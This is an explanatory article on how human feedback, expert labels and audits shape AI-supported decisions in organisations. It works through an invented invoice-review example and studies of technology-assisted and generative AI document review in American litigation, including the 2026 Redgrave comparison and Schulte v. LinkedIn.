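# Human feedback on AI-supported decisions in organisations, and the role of domain experts

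## How human feedback reaches an AI system at work

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to support decisions that their staff once made alone. The system produces a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. That response settles the case at hand, and it can also become human feedback if the organisation records it. Human feedback is any recorded human judgement on an AI output that someone uses to correct that output or change the system. Some of it comes from domain experts, who are people trained in the field the decision belongs to, such as lawyers, radiologists or senior engineers. The rest comes from others, such as clerks, customers or patients.

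The common name for this arrangement is human-in-the-loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to separate traditions that have since merged. The human's role was to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise grave actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and to supply training data in machine learning. An office worker who clicks "approve" beside an AI recommendation may now be doing all three at once.

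People can also oversee an AI system without approving every decision. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping once the volume of decisions rises, while aggregate review reveals harm to individuals late. Almost all practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default. Many expected to loosen this oversight as confidence grows, and one, from the energy industry, spoke of learning to "incrementally release the human".

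### One decision, from recommendation to repair

In an invented example, a wholesaler receives several thousand supplier invoices a month. An AI system compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then recommends "pay" or "hold" with a confidence score. It recommends paying an invoice for 40 cases of olive oil. The clerk who opens the invoice remembers that the driver phoned about breakages and that the warehouse took in only 36, so she chooses "hold". This is an override, a person's decision to act against the system's recommendation, and it corrects that one invoice.

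Whether the clerk's override corrects anything beyond this invoice depends on what the software stores. A usable record holds the invoice as the system received it, the recommendation and score, the system version, the clerk's decision and her reason. If the software keeps only the final status, nobody can later tell her override from a hold the system recommended. If it keeps the override without the reason, an analyst can count disagreements but can't tell whether the system misread a number or lacked a fact. In the olive oil case it lacked a fact. The breakage was reported only by phone, so retraining on invoices would not have helped. The fix is for the warehouse to log breakages where the system can read them.

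Someone has to read the overrides to notice a pattern in them. Suppose an analyst goes through a month of overrides, finds that sixty were made because of short deliveries, and reports this to the team that maintains the system. The team connects the warehouse log to the system, tests the new version on old invoices with known answers, and releases it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a control loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening. Its example is a radiologist who overrides particular AI outputs and also reports the pattern to those responsible for the wider system.

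The reporting half of that job is easily neglected. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how engineers build responsible-AI principles into working systems. They found tools for monitoring, for documenting where data and models came from, and for holding people accountable, but rarely found these tools connected in a closed loop. Many studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings, so the review is better evidence of what engineers publish than of what companies do.

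Acceptances are harder to interpret than overrides. When the clerk clicks "pay", she may have compared every line or only glanced at the total, and the record is the same either way. If the developers later retrain the system on those clicks as verified answers, they are partly training it on its own recommendations.

### What people give, and who gives it

An override is one of several forms that feedback takes. The table sets out the main ones, with examples from the same wholesaler.

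| Form | What the person does | Example | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Gives an answer for one case, to train or test the system | An accountant marks 2,000 old invoices "pay" or "hold" | Depends on what the labeller could see |
| Override | Acts against the recommendation | The clerk holds an invoice that the system would have paid | Arises only in cases that a person looks at |
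| Edit | Rewrites part of an output | The clerk corrects a draft letter to a supplier | Mixes errors with matters of taste |
| Preference | Picks the better of two outputs | The clerk chooses between two draft letters | Both may be wrong |
| Blind audit | Judges a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output | A senior accountant decides 200 past invoices afresh | Takes up expert time |
| Appeal | Contests a decision after the fact | A supplier disputes a held payment | Comes only from people who know of the decision and object to it |

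Organisations can count overrides and appeals without extra work, but both counts are biased because overrides and appeals arise where someone already suspects a mistake. A supplier whose payment the wholesaler wrongly holds will complain within days, but a supplier who is paid twice has no reason to write in. If the clerk also misses the duplicate, neither an override nor an appeal will record it. A low count of either may therefore reflect a very good system or a very inattentive office.

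A blind audit of randomly chosen cases avoids this, because the auditor looks at invoices that nobody has questioned. Blind review can also happen during ordinary work, if the software prompts the clerk for her own decision before showing the recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) lists such prompts as a promising improvement, but mainly argues that human oversight policies do not provide the protection people expect.

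The people who give feedback differ in what they know and how much time they have. End users work directly with the output and provide many edits and preferences, usually without reasons. Frontline staff, such as clerks, see the most cases and learn facts that never enter a database, but they also have a queue to clear. Domain experts are fewer and more expensive, so organisations tend to reserve them for writing labelling instructions, deciding disputed cases and carrying out audits. Outside auditors have no stake in how quickly cases are processed, but they lack local knowledge, such as the fact that a particular delivery driver phones when something breaks. The people affected by a decision often know more about their own case than anyone in the organisation, yet they may not be able to contribute until the decision has gone against them. These groups overlap. For example, a radiologist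 who uses an AI tool is both an end user and a domain expert.

### What the organisation does with it

The simplest use of feedback is to correct the decision a person is reviewing. This requires no engineering, but the system remains just as likely to repeat the mistake.

A second use of feedback is to change a rule or a prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each task. The wholesaler might decide that any invoice from a supplier with new bank details goes to a person, whatever the score. Such a change takes effect at once, and the people who made it can read what they changed. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes one in the radiology department of a large American hospital. The department was trying out a tool that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal to move urgent patients up the queue. The radiologists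 in charge reclassified one finding, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many X-rays went to the front.

To retrain a model, developers add the corrected cases to the training data, adjust the model's internal parameters to fit them, and test the result on labelled cases that they kept out of training. The model may then handle similar cases that no rule covers, but it may also get worse on others, which is why the test matters. Feedback does not change a model automatically. The hospital's tools were "frozen", meaning that they did not learn after installation, because of American regulatory restrictions at the time. Any improvement needed another round of approval, so radiologists could not have changed the tools just by overriding them, however often they did so.

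Finally, the organisation can withdraw the system, either for one class of cases or altogether. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists halting the system as one of the interventions available to overseers. To do this, the organisation needs someone with the authority to stop a tool that colleagues depend on, and enough staff who can still do the work by hand.

### When the right answer is itself a judgement

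Retraining and auditing both require a reference standard, the set of answers that count as correct when someone scores a system or a reviewer. Machine-learning developers call it "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* uses hiring as an example. To teach a model to pick good candidates, developers need data on candidates whom someone has already classified as "good" or "not good", and they then measure the model's accuracy against those classifications.

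Where the answers come from people, a sensible check is whether two people give the same ones. This is inter-rater agreement, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two accountants each label the same 100 invoices:

| | Second accountant: hold | Second accountant: pay |
|---|---|---|
| **First accountant: hold** | 10 | 10 |
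| **First accountant: pay** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 invoices, so the observed agreement O is 0.80. But each of them holds 20 invoices in 100. If they had scattered those holds at random, both would have chosen "hold" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both "pay" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, an expected agreement E of 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two actually filled:

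κ = (O − E) / (1 − E) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each accountant held half the invoices, chance would account for only 50% agreement, and the same 80% agreement would give a higher kappa of 0.6. A raw percentage therefore overstates agreement most when one answer is rare, as errors in a good system usually are.

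Low kappa values are common enough among careful people. When two researchers on the review by Nirujan and colleagues used written criteria to decide which studies to include, their kappa was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on the 455 papers they read in full. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

Kappa measures only consistency, so two accountants who learned the same wrong rule would score 1. The study by Lebovitz and colleagues concerns a deeper problem, which is that experts can produce respectable labels that leave out much of their expertise.

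The researchers spent January to November 2019 in the hospital, which they call Urbanside, and followed 23 radiologists with managerial roles as they assessed five AI tools. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 formal interviews. The tools' reported results were excellent. The main measure was the AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray had a reported accuracy of 0.989. A mammogram tool had 0.93, which was 0.11 better than radiologists. But all five tools gave disappointing results in the hospital's own pilots. For example, when the brain-tumour tool outlined the tumour on a scan, it included half the scalp.

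Looking for an explanation, the managers turned from who had made the labels to how they were made. For the mammogram tool, radiologists had labelled each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, which the developers withheld so that the radiologists and the tool would have the same input. Comparing new images with old ones is basic to the job, and the profession regards skipping it as malpractice. The breast-ultrasound tool used two cropped images and left out clinical facts that the radiologists thought very important. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish know-what, the explicit answer that fits in a data field, from know-how, the practised ways of looking, comparing and asking that experts use to reach an answer worth trusting. The labels recorded only know-what, and the experts who supplied it had been kept from using their know-how.

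The pilots also relied on labels, this time mostly from the hospital's own experts. When someone projected one of the in-house tumour outlines on a screen, colleagues criticised that too, and the managers learned that neuroradiology has several standards for drawing the boundary. A manager in the bone-age evaluation said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." The pilots therefore show that a tool's score can change a great deal depending on who makes the reference standard and what those people are allowed to see. They don't show that the tools were bad or that the published figures were false. The evidence comes from one hospital and five image-recognition tools, all from before the current generation of AI, but this effect doesn't depend on the technology.

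Better standards sometimes exist, but they are slow. Biopsies and long-term follow-up can confirm or refute a breast cancer diagnosis, though one manager pointed out that a missed cancer may take at least a year to become apparent. The future of the two breast tools remained unclear when the study ended, while the other three tools moved forward. The chest tool moved forward because it only set the order in which radiologists read X-rays. They would still read each one with their full range of methods, and the managers could accept false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases. The brain-tumour tool moved forward despite the scalp episode because the existing way of measuring tumours was, in one manager's view, horrible.

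### Checking turns into a job

This labelling, comparing and arguing takes work that plans for labour-saving systems tend to leave out. Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed a company in the international maritime trade for two years after it introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. The company created new roles and moved existing expertise into them, rather than simply replacing the people who had done the analysis. It also rearranged the division of labour between people and the algorithm several times.

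Grønsund and Aanestad call the new tasks auditing and altering. Auditing meant having people produce a reference standard and assessing the algorithm's output against it. Altering meant changing the algorithm and how the company gathered its data. At the wholesaler, the senior accountant who decides 200 invoices afresh would be auditing, and the team that connects the warehouse log would be altering. Both tasks need people who understand the trade. In the shipping case, this arrangement let the company keep the algorithm's performance in line with its requirements as its environment changed. The case shows that the people who check the output may need to be a permanent part of the system's staff, with a budget, although a single company is too little evidence to tell how often the arrangement works this well.

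### What checking does to the people who check

Three terms describe problems that can arise when people rely on automation. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation when it is wrong. Automation complacency is checking less carefully because the system is usually right. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. That describes the clerk fairly well, since the invoices are mostly fine and her attention goes to the phone when it rings. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in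 experts as well as novices, so training in the field does not by itself prevent it. Experimenters have since measured automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms.

Automation bias and complacency can look alike to an observer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated them by the kind of error the system makes after a long run of good performance. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, as when the system recommends paying a false invoice and the clerk pays it. Missing advice exposes complacency, as when a system that normally flags duplicate invoices fails to flag one and the clerk has stopped looking for them herself. An office that tests its staff only with wrong recommendations will not find out whether they still check for duplicates.

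The classic account of deskilling, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates all of these systems. It concerns industrial process plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor and to take over in an emergency. Bainbridge argues that skills deteriorate without use, and that the knowledge needed to handle unusual situations develops only through practice with feedback. Operators who only monitor neither use their skills nor get this practice, yet emergencies require more skill than normal operation. In her account, the first generation of monitors copes because they used to run the plant by hand, but their successors lack that experience. She therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

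Bainbridge doubted that monitoring could work even with skilled staff. Vigilance research had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also argued that if an organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, a person monitoring the computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task".

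Not all of this applies to an office. The half-hour limit comes from people watching for rare signals, whereas the clerk has to act on every invoice and often has evidence the system lacks, like the phone call. The decay of skill applies more directly, and so does one of the remedies. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The wholesaler could likewise give each clerk a daily batch of invoices with no recommendation attached, which would keep her in practice and also produce blind labels. Bainbridge was warier of making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting it.

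### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewers miss errors, and they also overturn decisions that were right. Whether a review pays for itself depends on both, and a simple test puts them together. Review pays when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K > c

The left side is the average benefit per case, where p is the system's error rate, d is the detection rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer catches), and L is the loss avoided by catching one. On the right side, f is the rate at which the reviewer wrongly overrides correct outputs, K is the cost of each wrong override, and c is the cost of one review.

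As an illustration with invented numbers, the wholesaler's system is wrong on 2% of invoices, the clerk catches 80% of those errors, and each catch saves $500. She also wrongly holds 1% of the good invoices, at $100 each in late fees and apologies, and each review costs $5 of her time. The errors she catches are worth 0.02 × 0.80 × $500 = $8.00 per invoice, and her own mistakes cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $100 = $0.98. That leaves a benefit of $7.02 against a cost of $5, so review saves the wholesaler $2.02 per invoice.

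If the clerk grows complacent and her detection rate, d, falls to 40%, the benefit drops to $4.00 − $0.98 = $3.02 and review loses money, even though she still opens the same invoices and clicks the same buttons. The break-even detection rate is about 60%. Few organisations could tell whether they are above or below their own break-even rate without a blind audit, because the overrides they can count do not include the errors that nobody caught.

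Improving the system makes review less valuable, much as a worse reviewer does. If p falls to 1% and the clerk still catches 80% of errors, the benefit is $3.01 per invoice, so reviewing everything no longer covers its $5 cost. A tired clerk facing even rarer errors is also unlikely to stay at 80% for long. The usual response is routing, which uses a score or a rule to choose which cases a person reviews. If the 2% system's confidence score can pick out the fifth of invoices where the error rate is 6%, leaving 1% among the rest, reviewing only that fifth yields $23.06 per reviewed invoice for the same $5. Spread over all invoices, the net gain is $3.61 each, against $2.02 for reviewing everything. However, two-fifths of the errors now pass unreviewed, and overrides will not record them, though a small random audit of the unreviewed invoices would.

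The test leaves out the value of the clerk's feedback. At a detection rate of 40%, the review costs $1.98 more per invoice than it saves, but it is still worth doing if the clerk's corrections save more than that by preventing future errors. They can do so only if someone records them and acts on them.

L also depends on whose losses are counted. The wholesaler bears the loss when it pays an invoice twice, but if it wrongly holds a small supplier's payment and the supplier can't make its payroll, most of the damage falls on others. A firm that counts only its own costs will see little reason to check for this second kind of error.

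## Lawyers who train and check document review software

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. The side that receives a request searches its own files, hands over the relevant ("responsive") documents and withholds any that are privileged, such as advice from its lawyers. The other side never sees the rest. A party that misses a relevant document may not be harmed by the mistake, and it can even gain if the document would have hurt its case. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires a lawyer to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules.

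Reviewing documents takes a lot of time. In *A Sprint to the Finish*, the software company Everlaw assumes that one person can label 60 documents an hour. At that rate, a case with 150,000 documents takes 2,500 hours, or about three weeks for 24 people. Most of that time goes on irrelevant documents. In the eight review tasks that Cormack and Grossman examined in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant.

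Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, collected evidence against many lawyers' assumption that the safest method is for a lawyer to read everything. In one study that they reanalysed, two professional teams read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%. (This measure, called overlap, ignores the documents that both teams rejected, whereas Cohen's kappa counts them.) A senior lawyer who knew the case then settled the disagreements. Judged by the settled answers, one team had found 77% of the relevant documents. The same review had found only 49% when the reference standard was instead the set of documents that the company had originally handed over.

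### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all truly relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are truly relevant. Suppose an expert reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents without seeing a tool's output and marks 73 of them relevant. An invented tool, run on the same 1,000, gives these results:

| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant | Total |
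|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool selects** | 66 | 154 | 220 |
| **Tool discards** | 7 | 773 | 780 |
| **Total** | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

The tool's recall is 66/73, or 90%, and its precision is 66/220, or 30%. Its elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 7/780, or 0.9%. In a real case, lawyers estimate this rate with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. In a discard pile of 300,000 documents, an elusion rate of 0.9% means that about 2,700 are relevant.

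A low elusion rate can be misleading. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a tool that discards every document has an elusion rate of only 1%, although its recall is zero. Lawyers therefore have to compare the estimated number of missed documents with the number found.

### Labelling a seed set

Technology-assisted review (TAR) covers methods in which people label some documents and software uses those labels to sort the rest. In the older version, a lawyer familiar with the case first labels a seed set, a starting batch drawn at random or by keyword search. A learning algorithm finds which features of the text go with each label and scores every other document. The lawyer then labels more documents, either random ones or those the model is least certain about, and the software retrains the model. As Torys' *I, Robot-Reviewer* explains, this continues until statistical samples indicate that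 the model is stable. The model then ranks the whole collection, and reviewers read the high-scoring documents and only samples of the low-scoring ones.

The expert does nearly all of the labelling at the start, and a misunderstanding in those labels can affect how the software ranks all the other documents. Some practitioners therefore argued that a senior partner, or even a committee from both sides, should review the training documents. The method saves junior lawyers many hours of reading, but it requires an expensive expert's time before anyone knows how well the model will work.

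Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article supplied early evidence that software could beat exhaustive reading. They used results from a 2009 exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock requests. A senior lawyer for each request answered the teams' questions, wrote guidelines for the human reviewers and made the final ruling on disputed documents. Grossman and Cormack compared five technology-assisted results with the work of law students and professional reviewers on the same requests. (One of the two teams behind those results, H5, used people to design precise search queries rather than machine learning.)

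Average recall was 77% for the technology-assisted reviews and 59% for the manual ones, and average precision was 85% against 32%. The difference in precision was highly statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not significant. On average, people in the technology-assisted reviews read 1.9% of the collection.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these to be plain errors, 31% to be misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% to be debatable. On a request about the destruction of documents, a reviewer had rejected an email whose writer expected to be "shredding 'till 11am". These findings need some caution because Grossman and Cormack sorted the errors themselves, chose the two teams out of eleven that they thought most likely to show an advantage, and included results that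 Cormack had helped to produce. The article shows that technology-assisted review can beat manual review, but not how often a commercial product will.

Courts soon accepted the method. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR). He held that lawyers should seriously consider TAR in cases with large volumes of data, provided they used a reasonable process with quality control. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* quotes a later decision from the same federal district, which called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party producing documents use TAR.

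### Retraining after each batch of decisions

Continuous active learning removes the separate training stage. Reviewers label an initial batch of documents, usually from a keyword search, and the software scores the rest of the collection. They then read and label the highest-scoring unread documents. These labels are the reviewers' decisions on those documents, and they also retrain the model, which produces a new ranking. The cycle repeats until the lawyers decide that they have found enough relevant documents.

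Cormack and Grossman (2014) simulated this process on four of the Enron requests and four real legal matters. They used stored decisions from earlier reviews in place of a human reviewer and added documents in batches of 1,000. The table shows how many documents a person would have to read to reach 75% recall in four of the eight tasks. The figures for the two older methods assume that someone stopped training at the best possible moment, which nobody could know in advance.

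| Task | Collection | Continuous active learning | Training on uncertain documents | Training on random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron: prepay transactions | 723,537 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Enron: financial forecasts | 723,537 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Enron: fantasy football | 723,537 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Real case: third-party subpoena | 293,549 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

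Training on uncertain documents looks almost as good here only because of that perfect stopping point. On the prepay request, someone who stopped training after 2,000 documents would have needed to read 237,000 in all. Random selection is risky when relevant documents are rare. For the financial forecasts request, a random seed set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, and continuous active learning that started from this set needed 637,000 documents to reach the same recall.

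The simulated reviewers made many mistakes. In one regulatory matter, only 31% of the documents the reviewer marked relevant were relevant under the reference standard, yet the method found 75% of the relevant documents after review of 11,000 of the 1.1 million documents. Cormack and Grossman concluded that a single fallible reviewer is good enough to train the software and that fears about imperfect labels were overstated.

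That conclusion is limited because the simulation counted a relevant document as found once the software had shown it to the reviewer, even if the reviewer then rejected it. In a real case, the opponent would never receive that document. The simulated reviewer also always gave a document the same label, while a real one might not. The method being tested was largely Cormack's own.

With continuous active learning, ordinary reviewers can supply most of the labels. Experts instead explain what counts as relevant, check the reviewers' decisions and decide when to stop. When to stop is a legal question, because American rules limit discovery whose burden outweighs its likely benefit. The total cost falls because people read fewer documents, though they still read thousands.

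### Writing instructions for generative AI

Generative AI tools can begin without any labelled documents. Before an ordinary human review, senior lawyers write a protocol, from a few pages to several dozen long, that tells reviewers what to mark relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study on a live legal matter, tested whether GPT-4 could follow such a protocol directly. The study likens the protocol to a prompt, so the same text can instruct either a person or a model.

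A lawyer drafts the instructions and runs the tool on a small sample of documents. The tool gives a decision on each document, with a written reason and citations to passages in it. The lawyer reads these, rewrites any instruction that the tool misapplied and runs the tool again. Once the sample results are good enough, the tool goes through the full collection, and lawyers check samples of both the selected and the discarded documents.

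The expert now contributes rules rather than examples. An error in a rule can be easier to find than an error among a thousand labels, because anyone on the team can read the rule. But a rule contains only what the expert could put into words, the same limit that Lebovitz and colleagues found in radiologists' labels. Relativity, a large seller of review software, published a case study of a contract dispute with more than 820,000 documents, in which the review team worked closely with two partners and a senior attorney who knew the case.

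Older TAR software presents documents to a lawyer, who decides on each. Generative AI can replace that first reading, which eliminates most of the junior lawyers' hours but not the expert's hours for drafting and checking. Relativity (2025) announced that it would include its generative review tool, aiR for Review, in the standard price of its cloud product.

### The 2026 comparison

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave released a comparison of generative AI with active learning by Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum, Eli Nelson and Kevin Reiss. In *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, an article on the results, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues argue that generative AI should have to outperform technology-assisted review (TAR), not just match it. They therefore chose a difficult task. The 45,004 documents came from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained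 evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal requirements; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

One lawyer ran aiR for Review. Separately, a team of 24 reviewers worked through the same collection over seven business days using Relativity's active learning software. An expert then set the reference standard by reading a random sample without seeing the AI's output. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reports these figures:

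| | Generative AI | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The AI's lower precision means more documents to read afterwards. If 7.3% of the collection was relevant, as in the expert's sample, the AI selected about 10,000 documents and the team about 5,400. At 60 documents an hour, a second reading would take about 166 hours for the AI's selection and 90 for the team's. The total would then be about 184 hours with the AI and 1,213 with the team, so the AI would still save more than 1,000 hours.

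Relativity makes both tools. Cimplifi, a legal services company, hosted the data and supplied the reviewers, who did not know that they were taking part in a study. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant, but Cimplifi is also a Relativity partner and advertises projects that use aiR in *Gold Partner, Gold Standard*. Relativity distributes the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and calls it independent. None of the three companies names a funder in its announcement of the study. Every company involved in the announcements has a commercial reason to welcome the figures, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

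The comparison depends as much on the team's 64% as on the AI's 88%. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that Keeling and his co-authors attribute the 64% to this particular team and set-up rather than to active learning in general. A better-run team might have narrowed the gap considerably.

The team also did not know how much it had missed. Its standard quality check, a sample of the documents it had set aside, suggested that it had found 100% of the responsive material, but the random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, it drops out of the production and becomes a training example, and that the standard check cannot detect this. The software may then rank similar documents lower. Treating the invoice clerk's clicks as verified answers carries the same risk, but here the lawyers had a quality check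 and it missed the problem. To measure recall for the whole process, an expert has to sample the documents that people rejected as well as those the software rejected.

### How firm is a standard of 73 documents?

The expert in the Redgrave study read 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive. Every recall figure in the comparison depends on those 73, so the figures could be inaccurate if the sample was by chance easier or harder than the rest of the collection, or if the expert was wrong.

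Statisticians can put a range on the effect of chance. For the invented tool that found 66 of 73 documents, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for recall of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 66/73, n is 73 and z is 1.96. This comes to 0.884 ± 0.069, or about 82% to 95%. Reading 1,000 documents has therefore produced an estimate with a margin of roughly seven points either way, because recall depends only on the 73 that were relevant. The same method can be applied to the real study. If its 88% and 64% stand for 64 and 47 documents out of 73, the intervals are about 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the team. They don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the AI's lead.

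The interval assumes that all 73 labels are right and that the expert missed nothing. If the expert changes some labels, the invented tool's recall moves even though its output stays the same:

| Change to the expert's labels | Relevant documents | Found by the tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 66 | 90% |
| Adds 10 that the tool selected | 83 | 76 | 92% |
| Adds 10 that the tool discarded | 83 | 66 | 80% |
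| Removes 10 that the tool selected | 63 | 56 | 89% |
| Removes 5 that the tool discarded | 68 | 66 | 97% |

Adding 10 relevant documents from the discard pile is the most damaging change in the table. They would be just over 1% of the 773 documents that both the expert and the tool had rejected, which nobody has a particular reason to look at again.

Keeling and his co-authors tested some of the expert's labels. After the blind review, the expert returned to 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the AI had predicted to be responsive. This time he could see the AI's reasons and citations. He changed 10 to responsive and another 6 to "borderline". If those 10 changes were right, his blind review had found 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or 88%, the same as the AI's score.

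This second test could only raise the AI's recall, because the AI had selected all 151 documents and each new responsive label added to its finds. The expert did not re-examine documents that he and the AI had both rejected, or see the AI's reasons for rejecting documents he had accepted. The ten label changes could have raised or lowered the active learning team's recall, depending on how many of those ten documents the team had found.

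Keeling presents the ten changes as evidence that the AI can help an expert find what he overlooked. Cameron objects that the AI may have persuaded the expert rather than corrected him, and says the study showed automation bias in real conditions. The claim about automation bias goes further than the evidence, because nobody established that the AI was wrong about these ten documents. The expert also kept his original label on 135 of the 151 documents. Still, Cameron is right that the study cannot separate correction from persuasion. It also cannot show how many labels the expert would have changed by rereading the documents without the AI's reasons.

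Cameron proposes repeating the test in both directions, with an independent expert reviewing the first expert's decisions. A stronger version would also mix in documents that the AI and the expert had agreed on, and would show the AI's reasons for only half of the documents. A panel could replace the single expert, like the physicians who judge the cases in the Kenyan study described later. Either change would take more expert time, but the extra time looks modest beside the 1,123 hours that the reviewers spent.

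An earlier study by some of the same lawyers found rather different results for aiR for Review. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared the tool's decisions on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter with those of human reviewers. The final article, in the University of Florida's *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. A pre-publication version gave 89% and 85%. Results were more mixed when the tool assigned documents to particular legal issues.

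Its precision was far above the 29% in the opioid study, but the tool may not have worked better, because precision depends heavily on how common relevant documents are. The invented tool wrongly selects 154 of 927 irrelevant documents, or about 17%, and its precision is 30%. If half the collection were relevant and the tool made errors at the same rates, its precision would be 84%. The two studies also used different documents, relevance rules and reference standards, so nobody can tell from these scores alone whether the tool had improved.

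### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no legal authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. That summer, a federal court in California ruled on a dispute over one such tool in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a lawsuit filed in 2022. The plaintiffs, who subscribe to LinkedIn's paid service, accuse the company of monopolising a market. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* recounts that a proposed settlement failed to win preliminary approval in 2025, so the parties went back to exchanging documents.

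LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would narrow the files with 25 search strings and then run aiR for Review on what remained. It had used no seed or training set. The AI was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and people were checking samples from each category of result.

The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run the AI on all the files of 19 employees. She refused. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were too narrow. However, she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

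Search strings can miss more relevant documents than the AI that reviews their results. In the four real matters in Cormack and Grossman's simulation, the requesting party had written or negotiated the keyword searches, which captured between 26% and 99% of the relevant documents. If LinkedIn's strings caught 80% and the AI then found 88% of those, the whole review would have found about 70%. An elusion test on the AI's discards alone would not detect the relevant documents that the strings had already excluded.

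The plaintiffs also asked for evidence of how well the AI was working, including elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking its predictions. Beeler refused on two grounds, according to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to disclose that it intended to use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so and answered further questions. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched, which courts allow only when someone identifies a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents, and Beeler concluded that this number alone did not justify a further audit (eDiscovery Today, *Discovery on Discovery*, 2026).

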